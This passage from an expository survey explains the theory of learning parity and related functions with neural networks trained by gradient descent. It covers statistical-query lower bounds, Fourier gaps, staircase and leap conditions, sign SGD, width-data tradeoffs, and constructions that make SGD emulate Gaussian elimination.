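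Their proof compares the gradient for the real labels with the gradient for labels that are coin flips. They define the gradient alignment as the average squared distance between the two over the random initial weights. If it is at most ε at the start, and stays so when Gaussian noise of the relevant sizes perturbs the initial weights, the accuracy after T steps is at most

1/2 + T√ε/(2τ)

where τ is the noise in each gradient. Training then follows almost the same path as it would on random labels. This general bound needs no class of targets and no symmetry of the target, and it holds for any network with a linear output layer, so others could apply it to functions besides parity.

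If the hidden weights instead start at +1 or −1 with equal probability, the same kind of network can learn the full parity. In the simplest version of the proof, the output weights start at zero, training changes only those weights, and a single step is enough.

Let h be the nonlinearity and b the bias, and let p be the parity of all the bits. Multiplying each bit xᵢ by a weight wᵢ of ±1 gives a new string of random bits z, and p(x) = p(w)·p(z). The correlation between the unit's output h(w·x + b) and the parity is therefore p(w)·D, where

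D = average of p(z)·h(z₁ + … + zₙ + b)

D is the same for every unit with the same bias. After one step of size η, each unit's output weight is η·p(w)·D. The trained network's output on an input x is then the sum over units of

η·D·p(w)·h(w·x + b)

The same substitution shows that each unit's contribution, averaged over w, is η·D²·p(x), which has the correct sign for every input. Individual contributions vary, but with enough units their sum has the correct sign for all 2ⁿ inputs at once.

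The number of units needed is of order nR²/D², where R is the largest value a unit can output. With a suitable bias, D² is of order 1/n. An ordinary ReLU unit can output up to about n, so order n⁴ units are needed. If the ReLU is capped at 5, order n² units are enough. Abbe and colleagues also prove that SGD with any batch size learns the full parity in polynomially many steps, and that training both layers with the hinge loss works too.

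The initial weights contain no information about the target, but they suit it unusually well. With ±1 weights, each hidden unit counts the input bits that agree with its weights, and the parity of that count gives the parity of the input up to a fixed sign. The same initial weights do not help with a parity over half of the bits, because the symmetry bound of Abbe and Boix-Adserà applies to them too. They still work if the target leaves out a fixed number of bits, but the proof then requires a number of units that grows faster with n.

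Small changes to the initial weights can remove the advantage. Abbe and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to weights of ±1. For the full parity, they prove that learning still succeeds if s is at most of order 1/n, and that it fails under the correlation loss if s exceeds some constant. It is not known whether learning succeeds when s is between these limits.

Their experiments used a larger network, with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU units, and trained all layers by SGD with the hinge loss and batches of 64. On the full parity of 50 bits, test accuracy averaged over seven runs fell as s increased. The network still learned something at s = 0.1 and s = 0.2, but not at the same values of s with larger input sizes. Results were similar whether training used fresh examples at every step or a fixed training set. These runs used neither the correlation loss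 nor the added gradient noise that the proofs assume, so the initial weights also matter outside the conditions of the proofs.

Two other kinds of discrete initial weights also failed at 50 bits. In the first, each weight was drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, so a unit's sum no longer corresponded to a simple count. In the second, a fifth, a third or half of the weights were zero and the rest were ±1. The zeros matter in a network with one hidden layer because a unit with a zero weight on even one bit has no correlation with the parity of all the bits. If a fifth of the weights are zero, only about one unit in 70,000 has nonzero weights on all 50 inputs. The deeper network in the experiment can combine units that use different inputs, so this may not fully explain its failure.

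### The shape of the loss surface

The same network and loss can be used with either kind of initial weights, so the loss surface has to allow for both outcomes. Shoshani and Shamir's lemma implies that, for the correlation loss, the surface is almost flat around most Gaussian weights. The ±1 weights lie in exceptional places where the surface has a usable slope. Neither result requires training to get stuck in a bad local minimum.

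The tree tensor networks of Furman and colleagues allow an exact study of this question. They represent a bit as the vector (1, 0) or (0, 1). A node that combines two such vectors can compute XOR by returning (1, 0) if they are equal and (0, 1) if they differ. When n is a power of two, a balanced tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of n bits.

Furman and colleagues' result that every local minimum is global holds for the squared loss and for "minimum-norm" weights. Weights are minimum-norm if no others compute the same function with a smaller sum of squares. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps get ever smaller, keeps weights minimum-norm if they start that way. Even when the weights are not minimum-norm, some path leads from any non-optimal point to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing along it. Furman and colleagues checked their main theorems with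 Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

The remaining obstacles are saddle points, which occur only where at least one node uses less than the full capacity of its connections. The flat saddle that Furman and colleagues found for parity is at the point where every entry of every node is 1/2. They call this solution half-learned, although the network outputs (1/2, 1/2) there for every input, which gives no information about the answer.

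Near this point, the loss can fall only if the output begins to correlate with the parity of all n bits. For this to happen, each of the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree must begin to respond to its two bits, and the root must begin to distinguish between the two answers. The improvement is proportional to a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes. For 32 bits there are 17 factors, and if each is 0.1, their product is 10⁻¹⁷. The proof shows that within a distance r of the saddle, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1).

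Several parts of this result do not carry over to ordinary networks. A tree tensor network uses each input only once, and its nodes have no nonlinearity such as ReLU. Some ordinary nonlinear networks have bad local minima, and Furman and colleagues show that bad minima can also appear in their setting if they relax the assumptions arbitrarily. They analyse one saddle and do not prove that training from random weights passes near it. Flat saddles of this type remain a possible explanation for why gradient descent fails to learn parity in ReLU networks.

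### A wave that only deep networks compute

Parity needs only one hidden layer, but gradient descent also cannot learn some functions that depth makes easy to compute. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, study a function based on Matus Telgarsky's triangle wave. The function takes one input between 0 and 1 and alternates between +1 and −1 across 2ⁿ equal intervals. A deep network can produce the wave by repeated folding. Each fold doubles the number of peaks, so a depth proportional to n is enough.

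Shallow networks can barely improve on a constant output of 0, which has a hinge loss of 1. For a network with at most √n layers and width q, Malach and colleagues prove that the loss is at least

1 − 2^√n·(2q)^√n / 2ⁿ

With n = 100, a ten-layer network of width 100 can therefore reduce the loss by less than 0.0001.

They then show that if no network with two hidden layers can approximate a target even slightly, gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn it either, and polynomially many steps leave the loss almost unchanged. The proof uses the derivative of the deep network's output with respect to each weight. Near standard initial weights, this derivative varies smoothly with the input, so a wide enough network with two hidden layers can approximate it. If the derivative correlated with the target, that network would too, which contradicts the assumption. The gradient is therefore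 close to zero, and the weights stay near their initial values, where the same argument applies. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length would not help in practice, because at finite precision such a small gradient is effectively zero.

The theorem assumes exact population gradients and a fixed number of inputs, and it does not apply to SGD. Its shallow networks may have a width exponential in the number of inputs. Its smoothness condition excludes ReLU, although Malach and colleagues expect the proof can be adapted to ReLU.

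An efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn every function in a class slightly better than chance if and only if there is a fixed list of polynomially many features whose weighted sums can slightly approximate each function. The class of all parities has no such list, but a class containing only the full parity does, because the list can consist of that parity alone.

For gradient descent, however, the existence of a shallow approximation is not sufficient, as the full parity shows.

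## Functions of a few bits

SGD can learn a parity over k of n bits when k is small, using computation that grows roughly as n^k. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 possible sets of three and about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten. Just 28 random examples are almost always enough to identify the right set of three, and 54 are almost always enough to identify the right set of ten.

Statistical queries are far less efficient. With N candidate sets and a tolerance of τ, a learner needs more than τ²(N − 1) queries, and N grows as n^k for fixed k. At a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 1,600 queries for three bits out of 100 and 1.7 × 10¹¹ for ten. Training a network with 10,000 weights takes 10,000 queries per step, so the bound is less than one step for three bits and about 17 million steps for ten.

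Gaussian elimination needs far fewer steps, but only if the labels are correct. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note a common belief that any algorithm needs n^Ω(k) steps to learn sparse parities when the labels are even slightly noisy. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

### A long plateau and a sudden drop

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the lower bound. They trained networks on parities of k bits, with k equal to 2, 3 or 4, from inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, and used fresh random examples at every step. Their main tests covered 15 network configurations. Six had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either a ReLU or the kth power as the nonlinearity. Eight used unusual nonlinearities, such as a sine wave, that allow a single unit to compute a parity. The last, called a PolyNet,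 multiplied k weighted sums of the inputs together.

They repeated the tests with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three kinds of random initial weights and three losses. For every combination, with at least one of four learning rates, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. This standard is lenient, because a configuration could fail in 80 per cent of runs and still meet it, but the results show that success does not depend on one lucky choice of network. A transformer and networks with just k hidden units also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

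In almost all of these configurations, the error stayed near that of random guessing for most of the run and then fell rapidly. In two of the networks with kth-power units, the error instead fell steadily from the start.

A plateau followed by a sudden drop is what one would expect if SGD wandered at random until it happened to hit the right set. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this explanation:

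- Random initial weights do not favour functions of few bits, so a blind search through the weights should take a time exponential in n. The observed times depended on k and grew only as a power of n.
- A random search through the possible sets would sometimes succeed almost immediately. In a million runs, none finished much sooner than the typical run.
- Runs that started from the same weights but drew different examples took similar times. Different initial weights led to very different times.
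- A wider network would search more sets in parallel and finish sooner. On parities over three of 40 bits, the training time stopped improving once the network was wide enough.

During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily, while the loss and accuracy stayed almost constant. This measure distinguished the runs from runs trained on pure noise.

### The Fourier gap

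The progress comes from a difference between relevant and irrelevant bits that is present in the very first gradient. Take a single ReLU unit without a bias, with all n weights equal to 1 and n odd, and the correlation loss. Let a(x) be 1 if the unit is on, which happens when more than half of the bits are +1, and 0 if it is off. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on bit i is minus the average of

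p_S(x)·xᵢ·a(x)

Since xᵢ² = 1, multiplying the parity by xᵢ removes bit i from the product if i belongs to S and adds it if i does not. The derivative is therefore, up to sign, the Fourier coefficient of the unit's on/off pattern at a set of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, or k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant.

For this on/off pattern, the coefficients at small sets shrink quickly as the sets grow, so the relevant weights receive larger gradients. An exact formula for the coefficients gives these sizes for 101 bits:

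| Bits in the parity | Gradient on a relevant weight | Gradient on an irrelevant weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.00040 | 99 |
| 4 | 0.00040 | 0.000012 | 32 |

Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two sizes the Fourier gap, which here is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting a gap of size γ takes about 1/γ² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, so the first gradient reveals the hidden set once the batch contains about n^(k−1) examples. For 101 bits, 1/γ² is about 650 for a parity over two bits and 6.6 million for a parity over four.

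The table has no row for three bits because this on/off pattern is symmetric, which makes it uncorrelated with any parity over two bits. A bias that moves the unit's threshold away from the middle removes the symmetry.

No single ReLU unit can compute the parity, but a hidden layer can combine several units to compute it once their weights single out the right bits. Barak and colleagues used this to prove that, for even k, SGD can learn the parity with one hidden ReLU layer. The layer's width depends on k but not on n, and the network starts from specially arranged weights of ±1. With the hinge loss and batches of order n^k log n, SGD reaches any desired error, and a single step is enough to reveal the hidden set.

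The experiments succeeded under much weaker conditions, including Gaussian initial weights and batches of one example. A proof for Gaussian weights would need a lower bound on the Fourier coefficients of the units' on/off patterns, which is hard to obtain. Barak and colleagues measured gaps in their trained networks that were within a small constant factor of the gap for equal weights. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem for Gaussian weights does not conflict with these results, because its bounds are too weak to matter for three or four bits.

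With small batches, the signal that one large batch would provide at once has to accumulate over many steps. Barak and colleagues analysed this process exactly in a simplified PolyNet. This network divides the input into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums together. Under the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, and for each relevant weight it is the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks.

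Suppose there are three blocks of 100 bits and every weight starts at 1. The three relevant weights stay equal, and their common value u grows at the rate

du/dt = u²

so that u = 1/(1 − t). The larger the weights become, the faster they grow, and u would become infinite at t = 1. Within each block, the relevant bit has to outweigh 99 irrelevant bits, whose combined contribution typically has a size of about 10. At t = 0.67, u has reached 3, and the network is right on about 51 per cent of inputs. At t = 0.9, u is 10 and the accuracy about 66 per cent. At t = 0.97, u is above 30 and the accuracy exceeds 99 per cent. The relevant weights grow throughout, but the accuracy depends on a product of three small correlations and barely changes until all of them are substantial. For three or more blocks, Barak and colleagues prove that the share of the time spent below 51 per cent accuracy approaches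 100 per cent as the blocks grow.

In the experiments, training time grew as a fixed power of n only on small instances, and the exponent increased for larger n. These results therefore do not establish that ordinary SGD stays near the lower bound for long inputs, and one cannot extrapolate the training time at 100 bits from the results for 30 or fewer. The increase is also further evidence against the explanation that SGD searches randomly through the candidate sets, because a random search would keep the same exponent.

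### Fewer examples with sign SGD

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a modified form of SGD does match the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. Their network has one hidden layer with the nonlinearity z^k, initial weights of ±1 and fixed output weights of ±1. Under the correlation loss, the gradient on the weight of bit i depends on the average of

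p_S(x)·xᵢ·k(w·x)^(k−1)

Expanding the power gives products of at most k − 1 different bits. For an irrelevant bit, p_S(x)·xᵢ is a parity over k + 1 bits, which is uncorrelated with all of these products, so the population gradient is exactly zero. For a relevant bit, p_S(x)·xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. This product appears (k − 1)! times in the expansion, so the gradient has size k! at the start.

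Each step moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, except that estimated gradients smaller than 0.1·k! count as zero. All weights also decay towards zero. In about half of the hidden units, the signs of the relevant weights agree with the output weight, and the updates keep those weights near ±1 while the irrelevant ones decay. On the order of k log n steps are enough.

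The noise in the gradient determines the batch size. The sum w·x is typically of size √n, so the gradient for a single example is of order k·n^((k−1)/2). For a signal of size k! to show in the batch average, the batch needs about n^(k−1)/((k − 1)!)² examples, apart from factors that depend on k and logarithms of n. Kou and colleagues calculate that their proof uses about n^(k−1) examples in total, while the earlier proof by Barak and colleagues uses about n^(k+1). For four bits out of 100, that is 10⁶ compared with 10¹⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each example provides one value for each of the roughly n weights of each unit, so n^(k−1) examples amount to about n^k scalar queries.

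The theorem shows that gradient methods can reach the lower bound, but the learner has to know k in advance, because the nonlinearity and the threshold depend on it. The theorem therefore does not cover a standard network trained without knowledge of the target.

### Trading width for data and time

The lower bound limits a product of several resources, so a learner can make up for a shortage of one with more of another. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, state this for a network with r weights that takes T steps, with an error of up to τ in each component of the gradient. If

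rT/(τ²δ) ≤ N/2

where N is the number of sets of k bits, then for at least one of these parities, the weights throughout training are independent of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The errors may be the worst possible within the limit τ. Since a gradient with precision τ takes about 1/τ² examples, the quantities in the trade are the size of the network, the number of steps, the number of examples and the willingness to accept a small chance of success.

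For parities of ten bits out of 100, N/2 is about 8.7 × 10¹². With δ = 0.1, a network with 10,000 weights, trained for 10,000 steps at a precision that takes 1,000 examples, gives a product of 10¹². This is less than N/2, so for some of these parities, the network has at least a 0.9 probability of learning nothing.

Edelman and colleagues also proved that such trades are possible in networks whose initial weights are mostly zero. Each hidden unit starts with weight 1 on s randomly chosen bits and weight 0 on the rest. If those s bits include the whole hidden set, the unit acts like one with only s inputs, and its Fourier gap is of order s^(−(k−1)/2) instead of n^(−(k−1)/2). With a smaller s, fewer units include the whole hidden set, but those that do need fewer examples.

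For four bits out of 100, a unit with s = 51 includes the hidden set about once in 16 draws, and a unit with s = 11 about once in 12,000. A unit that includes the set needs on the order of s³ examples, which is about 130,000 for s = 51 and 1,300 for s = 11. The full theorem multiplies this number by n² log n, although Edelman and colleagues note that truncating the gradients would remove the factor n². A wide network trains many units at once, so some of them are likely to include the hidden set.

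They tested this tradeoff in about 200,000 training runs, with 10 to 100,000 hidden units and fixed training sets of 100 to a million examples. Wide networks learned from far fewer than n^k examples. Within the tested range, wider networks succeeded more often and needed less data and fewer steps. Standard initial weights gave the same pattern, but sparse ones worked better, and starting each unit with two nonzero weights worked best.

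Barak and colleagues found that extra width eventually stopped helping, but they trained on fresh examples. The results may differ because lucky units matter most when data is scarce. With unlimited fresh examples, an average unit can also find the set, so additional lucky units help less.

With small training sets, the networks often fitted every training example long before they did better than chance on new ones, a delay known as grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) reports removing this delay on sparse parity by rescaling each layer's gradient so that learning proceeds at the same speed along all its principal directions.

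Larger training sets lowered the success rate or slowed learning in some of Edelman and colleagues' narrower networks. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found a similar effect in transformers trained on parities that are not sparse, because they depend on half of the input bits. Within 10,000 steps, some transformers reached lower accuracy when their training set contained more distinct examples. Their accuracy on the training set was low too, so the additional examples had slowed the optimisation.

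Having many units helps only if the units differ. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) therefore measure a network's effective width. This is roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all its hidden units to a given accuracy, so a thousand identical units have an effective width of 1.

Singh and colleagues ask how much effective width a network needs at the start so that the gradient reveals anything about an unknown set. They assume that each gradient component has an error of up to τ and that the hidden layer cannot change while every answer is zero. For parity, they show that the threshold is about

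n^(k−1)·τ²

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. This formula counts units that differ only in the signs of their weights as the same, since such units give equally strong signals about a parity. The general bound, without this adjustment, is weaker by a factor of n. For four bits out of 100 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 10,000 independent functions, although five ReLU units can compute the parity.

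The proof that this width is enough uses units that each add up a small pool of s bits. A pool needs to contain only k − 1 of the k hidden bits, because the gradient on the remaining bit's weight then depends on the parity of those k − 1. About (n/s)^(k−1)·log n units are enough to include a suitable pool for every possible set of k hidden bits.

If N examples give a precision of about 1/√N, the threshold is reached when the effective width times N is about n^(k−1), so more effective width can make up for fewer examples. Singh and colleagues tested a version of this on parities of three bits, with inputs of 5, 7, 9 and 11 bits. They summed an estimate of the effective width over all steps until the network succeeded, and this total grew roughly as n², as predicted. The evidence is limited because their estimate is only an upper bound on the effective width and 11 bits contain just 165 sets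 of three. Applying the theory to a whole training run also assumes that information from successive steps accumulates as in an average, even though the weights change between steps. In tests with 10 bits, increasing the effective width kept making the network fit the training examples faster, but beyond a certain point it no longer helped the network predict new ones sooner.

### Staircases

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. Compare these two functions of three unknown bits out of 100:

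x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A learner that measures correlations has to test up to 161,700 triples to find the first function, but it can find the second with at most 297 tests. It first tests the 100 single bits and finds that only x₁ correlates with the label. It then tests the 99 products of x₁ with another bit and finds x₁x₂, and finally tests the 98 products of x₁x₂ with a third bit.

Gradient descent can take the same route. For a ReLU unit under the correlation loss, the term x₁ gives the weight on bit 1 a gradient of constant size, because x₁·x₁ = 1 and the unit is on for about half of all inputs. The term x₁x₂ contributes the average of x₁·a(x) to the gradient on the weight of bit 2, where a(x) is the unit's on/off pattern. This average starts at about 1/√n but becomes large once the weight on bit 1 has grown. When the unit responds to both bits and has a suitable bias, its on/off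 pattern correlates with x₁x₂, which gives the weight on bit 3 a large gradient. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, all three weights start with gradients of order 1/n, and no simpler term helps any of them grow first.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) studied functions whose high-order terms can all be reached from lower-order ones through such chains. They proved that a layer-by-layer method that adjusts individual weights learns these functions in polynomial time on a class of deep networks. In their experiments, standard residual networks trained with SGD learned them too.

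*The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a condition for a network with one hidden layer to learn a function in a number of steps proportional to n. The function's terms must have an order in which each term introduces at most one new bit. This condition is necessary in the limit of very wide networks that the proof considers, and sufficient except for some special choices of the coefficients.

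Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this idea to larger jumps. To find a function's leap, one lists the parities with nonzero Fourier coefficients in some order and counts how many new bits each one introduces. The largest count is the biggest jump in that order, and the leap is the minimum of the biggest jump over all orders. The function x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1. The leap of x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ is 2, because after x₁ the second term introduces two new bits.

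They conjecture that, for functions of a fixed number of bits, SGD with one fresh example per step needs about n^(L−1) steps for a leap L of at least 2, and about n steps for a leap of 1. The conjecture concerns fully connected networks with the squared loss and initial weights that have no preferred direction. It also allows for exceptional coefficients. For three functions of ten bits out of 100, it gives the following figures, without constants and logarithms:

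| Function | Leap | Examples for SGD | Examples with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁···x₁₀ | 10 | 10¹⁸ | at least 10²⁰ |
| x₁···x₅ + x₁···x₁₀ | 5 | 10⁸ | at least 10²⁰ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁···x₁₀ | 1 | 100 | at least 10²⁰ |

The last column is for kernel methods, which learn only the weights of features that were fixed in advance, independently of the data. The resources they need depend on the number of bits in the largest term, so the simpler terms do not make learning easier.

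Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100-bit inputs to learn the sum of x₁, x₁···x₅, x₁···x₉ and x₁···x₁₄. The jumps are 1, 4, 4 and 5 bits. The loss fell in stages separated by plateaus, as the network learned the terms in this order. The stage lengths were roughly in line with n steps for the first term, n³ for each of the next two and n⁴ for the last.

Their proof of the upper bound covers only part of the conjecture. It applies to Gaussian inputs, particular kinds of target and smooth nonlinearities. It also assumes that the hidden layer is trained before the output layer and that the size of the hidden weights is limited at every step. For random bits, Kou and colleagues later proved that the predicted n^(k−1) examples are enough to learn a single parity, but with sign SGD and large batches.

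The restriction to a fixed number of bits also matters. If the number of relevant bits grows with n, a function can have single-bit terms that reveal all of them, giving it a leap of 1, and also include a parity over a large share of them. Abbe and colleagues point out that SGD may then find the relevant bits quickly but still fail to learn the parity.

### Correlations and other queries

Abbe and colleagues prove a lower bound of order n^L for learning functions of leap L on random bits with correlational statistical queries, which estimate the average of the label times a function of the input. Population gradients of the squared loss depend on the label only through such averages, so the bound covers gradient descent with noisy population gradients, but not SGD on single examples.

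Restricting queries to correlations makes no difference for a single parity, because when labels are ±1, no statistical query reveals more about the target than a correlation does. The lower bound of order n^k for sparse parities therefore applies to all statistical queries.

With more than two possible labels, other queries can be more powerful. Take the function

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄

which has a leap of 3. Its square is 2 + 2x₃x₄, so a learner that can ask about y² can find bits 3 and 4 by testing pairs. It can then multiply y by x₃ and test the remaining pairs to find bits 1 and 2. For 100 bits, this takes at most 4,950 + 4,753 = 9,703 tests, far fewer than the 161,700 triples. The leap therefore does not set a lower limit for every algorithm that uses statistical queries.

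### Gaussian inputs and reused examples

For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials take the place of parities. The first three nonconstant ones are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, which are uncorrelated with each other when z has a standard normal distribution. Suppose the label is a function of a single weighted sum z = v·x, where v is an unknown direction. The information exponent k is the order of the first nonconstant Hermite polynomial that correlates with this function. According to a result by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, cited by Abbe and colleagues, SGD with fresh examples needs about n steps when k = 1 and about n^(k−1) steps when k is at least 2.

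The reason is similar to the one for parity. A random initial direction typically has a correlation with v of about 1/√n. If the target starts at order k, the gradient towards v is proportional to the (k − 1)th power of that correlation. The gradient's size is therefore about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. For Gaussian inputs, the leap weights each new variable by its order, so z³ − 3z has a leap of 3 although it depends on only one variable. In this setting, Abbe and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound for correlational queries, which grows as n^(L/2), but they conjecture that the true growth is n^L.

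Transforming the label can lower the information exponent. The label y = z³ − 3z has no correlation with z or with z² − 1, so its information exponent is 3. Squaring the label lowers the exponent to 2, because the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36. Cubing it lowers the exponent to 1, because the average of y³z is 324. A learner that can use y³ therefore needs about n examples to find the hidden direction, instead of n². The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the label can reach, which is 1 here.

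SGD can apply such transformations by using the same example twice. The first step on an example changes a unit's weights by an amount proportional to y. When the unit receives the same input again, its weighted sum has shifted by an amount that also depends on y. The second gradient multiplies y by a function of this shifted sum, so it contains terms in y² and, in general, higher powers. If the second step used a new example, the shift would come from a different label and these terms would not appear.

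Abbe and colleagues conjectured that training with several passes over the data can reduce the number of examples from about n^(L−1) to n^(L/2), but not below n. For z³ − 3z, that would be about n^1.5, still more than a learner using y³ needs.

For a single parity, powers of the label add no information, because y² is always 1 and y³ is y. Reusing examples can still reduce the amount of data needed, as in the experiments by Edelman and colleagues, but the network must then be wider or train for more steps.

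## Networks initialised to run another learning algorithm

SGD can learn parities by carrying out Gaussian elimination if the network's initial weights are specially constructed. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved this in *On the universality of deep learning* as one case of a general theorem.

Suppose some algorithm learns a class of functions from random examples in polynomial time, with accuracy α on targets drawn from the class. Then there is a polynomial-size network on which SGD, using one fresh example per step and polynomially many steps, matches that accuracy up to a difference that vanishes as n grows. A program can compute the network's initial weights in polynomial time, without knowing the target or seeing any examples. The theorem does not apply to classes that no efficient algorithm can learn.

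For any fixed c, a single initial network works for every class that some algorithm learns with at most n^c examples and n^c time per example, so the designer does not have to know the class.

### How a gradient writes to memory

An algorithm that reads examples one at a time uses each example to compute which bits of its memory to change, and then changes them. After the last example, it computes a prediction from its memory and a new input. A network of polynomial size can perform any of these computations. However, SGD would normally alter the weights that perform them, and the network can change its memory only through SGD.

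Abbe and Sandon protect the computing part with a nonlinearity that has flat stretches. For example, a unit might output 0 for every sum below 1/4 and 1 for every sum above 3/4. While its sum is in one of these ranges, a small change in its input weights doesn't change its output, so the gradient for those weights is exactly zero and SGD doesn't change them.

The network stores its memory in the weights on connections from a constant input. Each weight can affect the output along a path that other units open or close. When the path is closed, it runs through a unit on a flat part of its activation function, so the weight's gradient is zero and the stored bit does not change.

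A simplified version with labels 0 and 1 shows how SGD writes a bit. Let a memory weight w start at 0 and add g·w to the network's output N(x), where g is 1 if the path is open and 0 if it is closed. The computing part reads w only through flat units, which do not contribute to the gradient. With the squared loss (y − N(x))², one step of size η changes w by

2η·(y − N(x))·g

The network outputs 0 until it has filled its memory. If the label is 1 and η = 1/2, the step therefore raises w from 0 to exactly 1 when the path is open and leaves w at 0 when the path is closed. If the label is 0, the error is zero, so no weight changes.

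The network needs n rows of n + 1 memory weights to run Gaussian elimination, and each row stores one equation. In the earlier example with four bits and the hidden set {1, 3, 4}, the network might have stored c₁ + c₂ = 1 and c₂ + c₃ = 1 when the input 1011 arrives with the label 1. This gives the equation c₁ + c₃ + c₄ = 1. The computing part adds the first stored equation, which leaves c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 0, and then the second, which leaves c₄ = 1. It then opens the paths of two weights in an empty row, one for c₄ and one for the right-hand side, and SGD sets both to 1.

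The network's predictions do not improve until it has n independent equations. The computing part can then solve for the hidden set and output the correct parity of any input, so the error stays at zero and training changes nothing.

In this version, the network learns only from examples with the label 1. For parity, this only doubles the number of examples needed, because equations with a 1 on the right-hand side are enough to determine the set. For other targets, ignoring the examples that the network already predicts correctly would distort the sample. Abbe and Sandon therefore add random bits to each input. For instance, if the network uses one of these bits as its guess, the guess is wrong for half of the examples regardless of their labels, so the examples that change the memory are a fair sample.

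The full construction also has to erase bits and withstand small errors. With n bits and T examples, it still works if every weight shifts by up to 1/(n²T) at each step. For 100 bits and 200 examples, that is one two-millionth.

### What averaging removes

The lower bound for statistical queries does not apply here, because SGD on single examples does not use averages. Suppose the memory is empty and the network stores the first equation unchanged. The weight for bit i then changes by y·zᵢ, where the label y and the bit zᵢ are each 0 or 1. When the label is 1, these changes copy the whole equation into memory.

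The average change over all inputs is the probability that the label and bit i are both 1. If the hidden set contains at least two bits, this probability is 1/4 whether or not bit i belongs to the set. The population gradient would therefore write the same numbers into memory for almost every parity.

Abbe and Sandon also proved a bound that shows how the batch size matters. Suppose each step uses m fresh examples and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The accuracy then exceeds 1/2 by at most

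(J/σ)·(1/m + κ)^(1/4)

Here κ is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random, which is 2⁻ⁿ for parities. J is roughly the total length of the updates when the same network trains on random labels. With J/σ = 10, the bound gives no information about training on one example at a time, but for parities on 100 bits and batches of 10¹² examples, it limits the advantage over guessing to 0.01.

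### Batch size and numerical precision

Ordinary batches are much larger than one and much smaller than 10¹². In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed that what SGD can learn from such batches depends on the numerical precision of the gradient. In their model, SGD clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, averages the clipped gradients over a batch of b fresh examples, and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ, with an error of up to 3ρ/4. With d bits of precision, ρ is 2^(−d).

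Let b be the minibatch size and ρ the gradient precision. If bρ is less than 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can learn anything that some algorithm can learn from examples, with only a polynomial increase in resources. If b grows faster than log(n)/ρ², SGD on networks of polynomial size, run for polynomially many steps, can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can learn. What SGD can learn between these two conditions is unresolved.

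For example, 8 bits of precision give ρ = 1/256. With batches of 16, bρ is 1/16, so SGD can learn parities of any size. For 100 input bits, log(n)/ρ² is about 300,000. Batches of ten million are well above this, so SGD cannot learn parities efficiently with them. The 300,000 figure is only a rough scale, because the condition describes growth with n and gives no exact cutoff.

Parity shows why a precision of about 1/b matters. Suppose the memory is empty and the batch contains 16 examples. The average change to the weight for bit i is then the number of examples in which the label and bit i are both 1, divided by 16. If the rounding is fine enough to recover this number, the network can check whether it is odd or even. Doing this for every bit and for the label adds up the equations in the batch modulo 2. The sum of correct equations is also correct, so each batch provides one equation for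 Gaussian elimination. This method fails if the rounding error is too large to distinguish odd from even.

To run arbitrary learning algorithms, Abbe and colleagues designed a sequence of queries on fresh batches that extracts a complete example drawn from the right distribution. Doubling the batch size requires only one more bit of precision.

A similar condition, ρ < 1/(8m), applies to gradient descent that uses the same m training examples at every step. Gaussian elimination on 100 bits with 110 examples would need ρ below 1/880, or ten bits of precision. Gradient descent on a fixed training set can therefore learn parities too. But Abbe and colleagues point out that deep networks often train with only a few bits of precision.

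### How much memory learning takes

Learning a parity requires far more memory than computing it. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any algorithm with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many random examples to learn parities. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) shows that this holds even if the algorithm only has to learn the parity approximately. Gaussian elimination uses about (n + 1)² bits, roughly 25 times Raz's limit.

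When SGD uses each example only once, the weights have to store everything it learns. Abbe and Sandon concluded that SGD cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples if the number of weights grows more slowly than n²/log n and each weight has on the order of log n bits. Their construction, which has size of order n² and depth of order log n, comes close to this limit.

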